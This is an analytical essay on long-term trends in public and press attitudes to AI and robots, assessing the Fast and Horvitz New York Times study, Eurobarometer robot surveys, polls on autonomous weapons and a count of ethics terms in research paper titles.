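The most thorough study of the coverage is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz; Horvitz had commissioned and co-chaired the Asilomar panel. They collected everything the *New York Times* published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, more than 3 million articles. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000. Three paid workers, recruited through an Amazon website for small jobs, read each paragraph. The workers rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was, and ticked on a list any hopes and fears they recognised in it.

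Coverage of AI shrank after 1987, when the industry slumped, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Pessimistic articles became much more common after 2009, but so did optimistic ones, especially about health care.

The individual fears had different histories:

- **Loss of control:** the share of AI articles that mentioned it more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.
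- **Work:** articles about AI taking jobs became much more common in the last years of the study, while articles about AI making work easier became less so.
- **Ethics:** this concern grew too, partly because of the same fears about dangerous machines. One example is a 2015 article on why Musk and Hawking worried about machines without morality.
- **Military use:** Fast and Horvitz tracked it but did not name it among the fears that had clearly grown. It was certainly an old association. In the 1950s, the *Times* had called the guided missile "the almost human robot of the skies".

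The list didn't include discrimination. Fast and Horvitz took their categories partly from the Asilomar panel and the hundred-year study, and they used "ethics" to mean a machine's lack of moral reasoning, which is closer to machine ethics than to Sweeney's work on advertisements. Their study therefore can't show whether readers were hearing more about unfair software.

### How far to trust the count

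The *Times* is one newspaper, with an unusually educated readership. The keyword search also missed stories about a credit-scoring "algorithm" or an armed "drone" unless the same paragraph mentioned AI or robots. If reporters in 2015 wrote "artificial intelligence" where they would once have written "software", part of the rise comes from a change of vocabulary.

The most striking result is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a few articles could visibly change a single year's figure. The ratings of mood are also rough, since the workers agreed only 70 per cent of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic.

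Because mentions were so scarce, Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers had ticked it. They tested this rule on military uses by rereading every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked, and found that 81 per cent really expressed the concern. Requiring two ticks would have removed all the errors but lost 41 per cent of the genuine mentions. They didn't look for paragraphs that all three workers had missed, and they published no test of the rule for loss of control in the *Times*.

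Such errors don't necessarily exaggerate a rise. Suppose genuine mentions rose from 1 to 5 per hundred AI articles, and mistakes added 1 per hundred throughout. The count would rise from 2 to 6, making a fivefold increase look threefold. The errors would exaggerate the rise only if workers made more of them with recent articles than with old ones, which is possible but untested.

A bigger difficulty is that journalists can mention a fear without sharing it. One of the paragraphs Fast and Horvitz print to illustrate loss of control is the opening of John Markoff's 2009 front-page story about a panel that largely discounted the danger.

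They also trained a program on the workers' ratings and ran it on posts from the discussion site Reddit that mentioned artificial intelligence between 2010 and 2015. Concern about loss of control became more common there too. This helps confirm that the trend wasn't limited to one newspaper, but Reddit users read and discuss the news, so their posts are hardly independent evidence of what they would have thought without it.

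The timing also can't show what caused the rise. Fast and Horvitz called the cause unclear, and noted that the rise followed both Markoff's story and a revival of neural networks. But the image-recognition contest that made deep learning famous took place in 2012, when coverage had been rising for more than two years. Singer's bestseller on military robots also came out in 2009, and Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A single newspaper's yearly totals can't separate the effects of these events, because there is no similar newspaper, unaffected by one of them, to compare it with. Public anxiety also led to coverage, since Horvitz started his hundred-year study partly in response to it and the *Times* then reported on the study.

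### Europeans and robots

The European Union did ask the same questions more than once. In early 2012 interviewers for Eurobarometer, its regular opinion survey, visited 26,751 people in 27 countries and asked whether their general view of robots was positive or negative. European Sources Online reports that 70 per cent had a positive view. Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012) reports that only 12 per cent had ever used a robot.

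Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?* reports that 64 per cent of British respondents chose military and security work when asked where robots should be used as a priority, and that 61 per cent wanted robots banned from caring for children, the elderly and the disabled. The interviewers had first described a robot as a machine that helps people, for instance on a factory floor, by cleaning or in a disaster rescue, so respondents had little reason to think of the Terminator. "Military and security" could include robots that defuse bombs, so the answer doesn't show that the British wanted machines to choose whom to kill.

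Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, compared the 2012 survey with its 2014 and 2017 successors, covering 80,396 people in total. The scores below run from 0 to 9, with higher scores being more favourable.

| Average score | March 2012 | December 2014 | March 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General view of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| Comfort with a robot assisting you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
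| Comfort with a robot operating on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Comfort with travelling in a driverless car | Not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

This is the best evidence that people changed their minds and did not just hear more about the subject. The change was modest, and Europeans still had a fairly good opinion of robots in 2017. Attitudes worsened most towards robots at work, and nearly all of that decline came after 2014, while Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent figure was spreading through newspapers and banks. Respondents became slightly more comfortable with robot surgeons and driverless cars, so they were not growing more afraid of machines in general.

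Gnambs and Appel suspected that warnings about jobs had played a part, but they could not test this. The belief that robots take jobs was older than the warnings. *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*, Juretzki's slides on the 2014 survey, put the share who agreed that robots steal people's jobs at 70 per cent, the same as in 2012.

There is no comparable series on superintelligence. Fast and Horvitz cite a 2015 British poll in which one in three people considered AI a threat to humanity, but without results for the same question from before Hawking's and Musk's warnings, nobody can tell whether that share had risen.

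### Polls on autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch had argued that killer robots offended the public conscience. Charli Carpenter tested this claim in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013), for which YouGov polled 1,000 Americans in May 2013. YouGov told respondents that people fly drones by remote control but that several nations were developing weapons that could decide to fire "without a human in the loop", and asked how they felt about this trend. A majority were opposed, and 39 per cent of respondents were strongly opposed. In a second question, 53 per cent supported the campaign for a treaty, while 28 per cent weren't sure.

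YouGov varied the wording, so that some people read about "lethal robots" and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and others about autonomous weapons and a campaign to ban them. The answers didn't differ significantly. The campaign's name doesn't seem to have put the public off or frightened them into agreeing, though Rosert and Sauer may be right that it made the subject easy for opponents to dismiss.

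In *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), the Open Roboethics initiative published the answers of 1,002 people to an online survey in fourteen languages. Anyone could take the survey and pass on the link, so the results describe people interested enough to respond. Asked whether lethal autonomous weapons should be developed or used, 56 per cent said no. The survey's most prominent figure was that 67 per cent wanted all types banned, but that question was conditional on a ban. It began "If certain types of LAWS are to be internationally banned" and asked which type should be.

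The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested whether Americans' support for autonomous weapons depended on the circumstances. He asked some respondents a plain question and told others that the weapons would protect US troops, or that they were or were not more effective than the alternatives. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) reports that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, and concludes that public opposition was "contextual".

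The table shows the answers to the most straightforward question in each poll. The last row comes from a survey that the campaign commissioned and Human Rights Watch reported in *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021).

| Poll | Sample | In favour | Against | Not sure or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans, matched to the population | 26% | 55% | 18% |
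| Open Roboethics initiative, 2015 | 915 volunteers who answered this question, many countries | 39%, mostly with limits on use | 56% | 5% |
| Horowitz, 2016 | Americans, not a representative sample | 38% | 48% | 15% |
| Ipsos for the campaign, 2020 | Online, 28 countries | 21% | 62% | 17% |

*How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* (Millar and Moon, 2015) explains how a question's wording can change what a survey measures. People asked whether their government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism can answer without knowing what a phased cyclotron is, because they have an opinion about terrorism. A question about using autonomous weapons to protect troops may likewise measure opinions about protecting troops. But if the question leaves out the purpose, people who know nothing about the weapons may picture the Terminator. Millar and Moon both worked on the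 Open Roboethics poll, whose question about a ban has its own bias.

In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected to Horowitz's experiment. She complained that it gave people reasons to support the weapons but no scenarios in which robots malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. She compared this to telling people that a bomb is ticking and that torture works, then asking whether they support torture. Some will say yes, she argued, but that doesn't mean they have no moral objection to it.

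Horowitz replied that he had wanted to know how much context mattered, not to measure conscience, because most people know little about autonomous weapons and politicians and campaigners would supply the context in a real debate. He had left out a condition in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he expected it only to increase the opposition.

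He was right that opinions so easily moved are weak evidence of what humanity's conscience demands, and Carpenter was right that his design could show only how opposition softens, not how support does. A later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China partly filled that gap. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

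Public support for AI weapons seems to depend on whether rivals are developing them. In a 2018 Brookings poll of 2,000 American internet users, support for developing such weapons rose to 45 per cent if adversaries were already doing so, with 25 per cent against. This is close to Robert Work's position in 2016, and it suggests that public opposition might not last once an arms race begins.

Opposition in the campaign's own polls rose from 56 per cent in January 2017 to 61 per cent in December 2018 and 62 per cent two years later. But the number of countries polled grew from 23 to 28, which may account for some of the increase. Amnesty International puts American opposition in 2018 at 52 per cent, slightly below Carpenter's 55 per cent in 2013. The pollsters and wording were different, but there is no sign that five years of campaigning turned more Americans against the weapons. Most of those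 who had an opinion seem to have disliked the idea as soon as someone described it to them.

### Ethics in the titles of research papers

Researchers' interest in ethics is easier to measure than public concern. In *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) searched the titles of 110,108 papers from leading computing conferences and journals for 28 terms such as "ethics", "privacy" and "unemployment". They removed matches unrelated to ethics.

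Six leading AI and robotics conferences had only 20 matches between them in 2016. Twelve came from the AAAI's annual conference, twice as many as in 2008, but the conference had also doubled in size, so the rate stayed at about 1.7 matches per hundred titles. The two robotics conferences, which were closest to Veruggio's field, had no matches from 2013 to 2015. By this measure, newspapers became interested in the ethics of AI well before most researchers did.

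The measure misses a lot. Its list of terms includes "security" but not "safety", "fairness" or "discrimination", so Chouldechova's paper on risk scores might not be counted, and nor might a paper on safe shutdown. Prates and colleagues also left out workshops, where researchers on fairness and safety had many of their discussions. Their count is good evidence that ethics was marginal in the conferences' main programmes, but it is a poor guide to how many researchers cared about it.

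### Polls and media studies of 2025 and 2026

Although Europeans had become less enthusiastic about robots at work, the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that more than 60 per cent had a positive view of robots and AI at work, and over 70 per cent thought they improved productivity. The question now covered AI as well as robots, so the figures don't show whether opinion had recovered since 2017.

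*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and 57 interviews with AI professionals. It identifies three main disputes about AI: whether it comes from rules that people write or emerges from enormous amounts of computing, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. In Fast and Horvitz's list, the only worry about the pace of AI was that it was too slow. Anthis and colleagues were studying how people make sense of AI, so they don't report how many people take each side.

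*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is the most detailed recent poll on weapons. It surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI, from non-lethal advice to fully autonomous killing. Support fell as the AI became more independent, and autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country. But people who objected to it on principle were not generally more hostile to the other uses. The best predictor of support for military AI was believing that AI is generally beneficial.

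Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them see military AI as a strategic necessity, which would fit the Brookings result. Campaigns that make people more afraid of AI might therefore not make them more willing to give up AI weapons. Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026, the month before the school in Minab was bombed, so the survey can't show whether the bombing changed anyone's mind.
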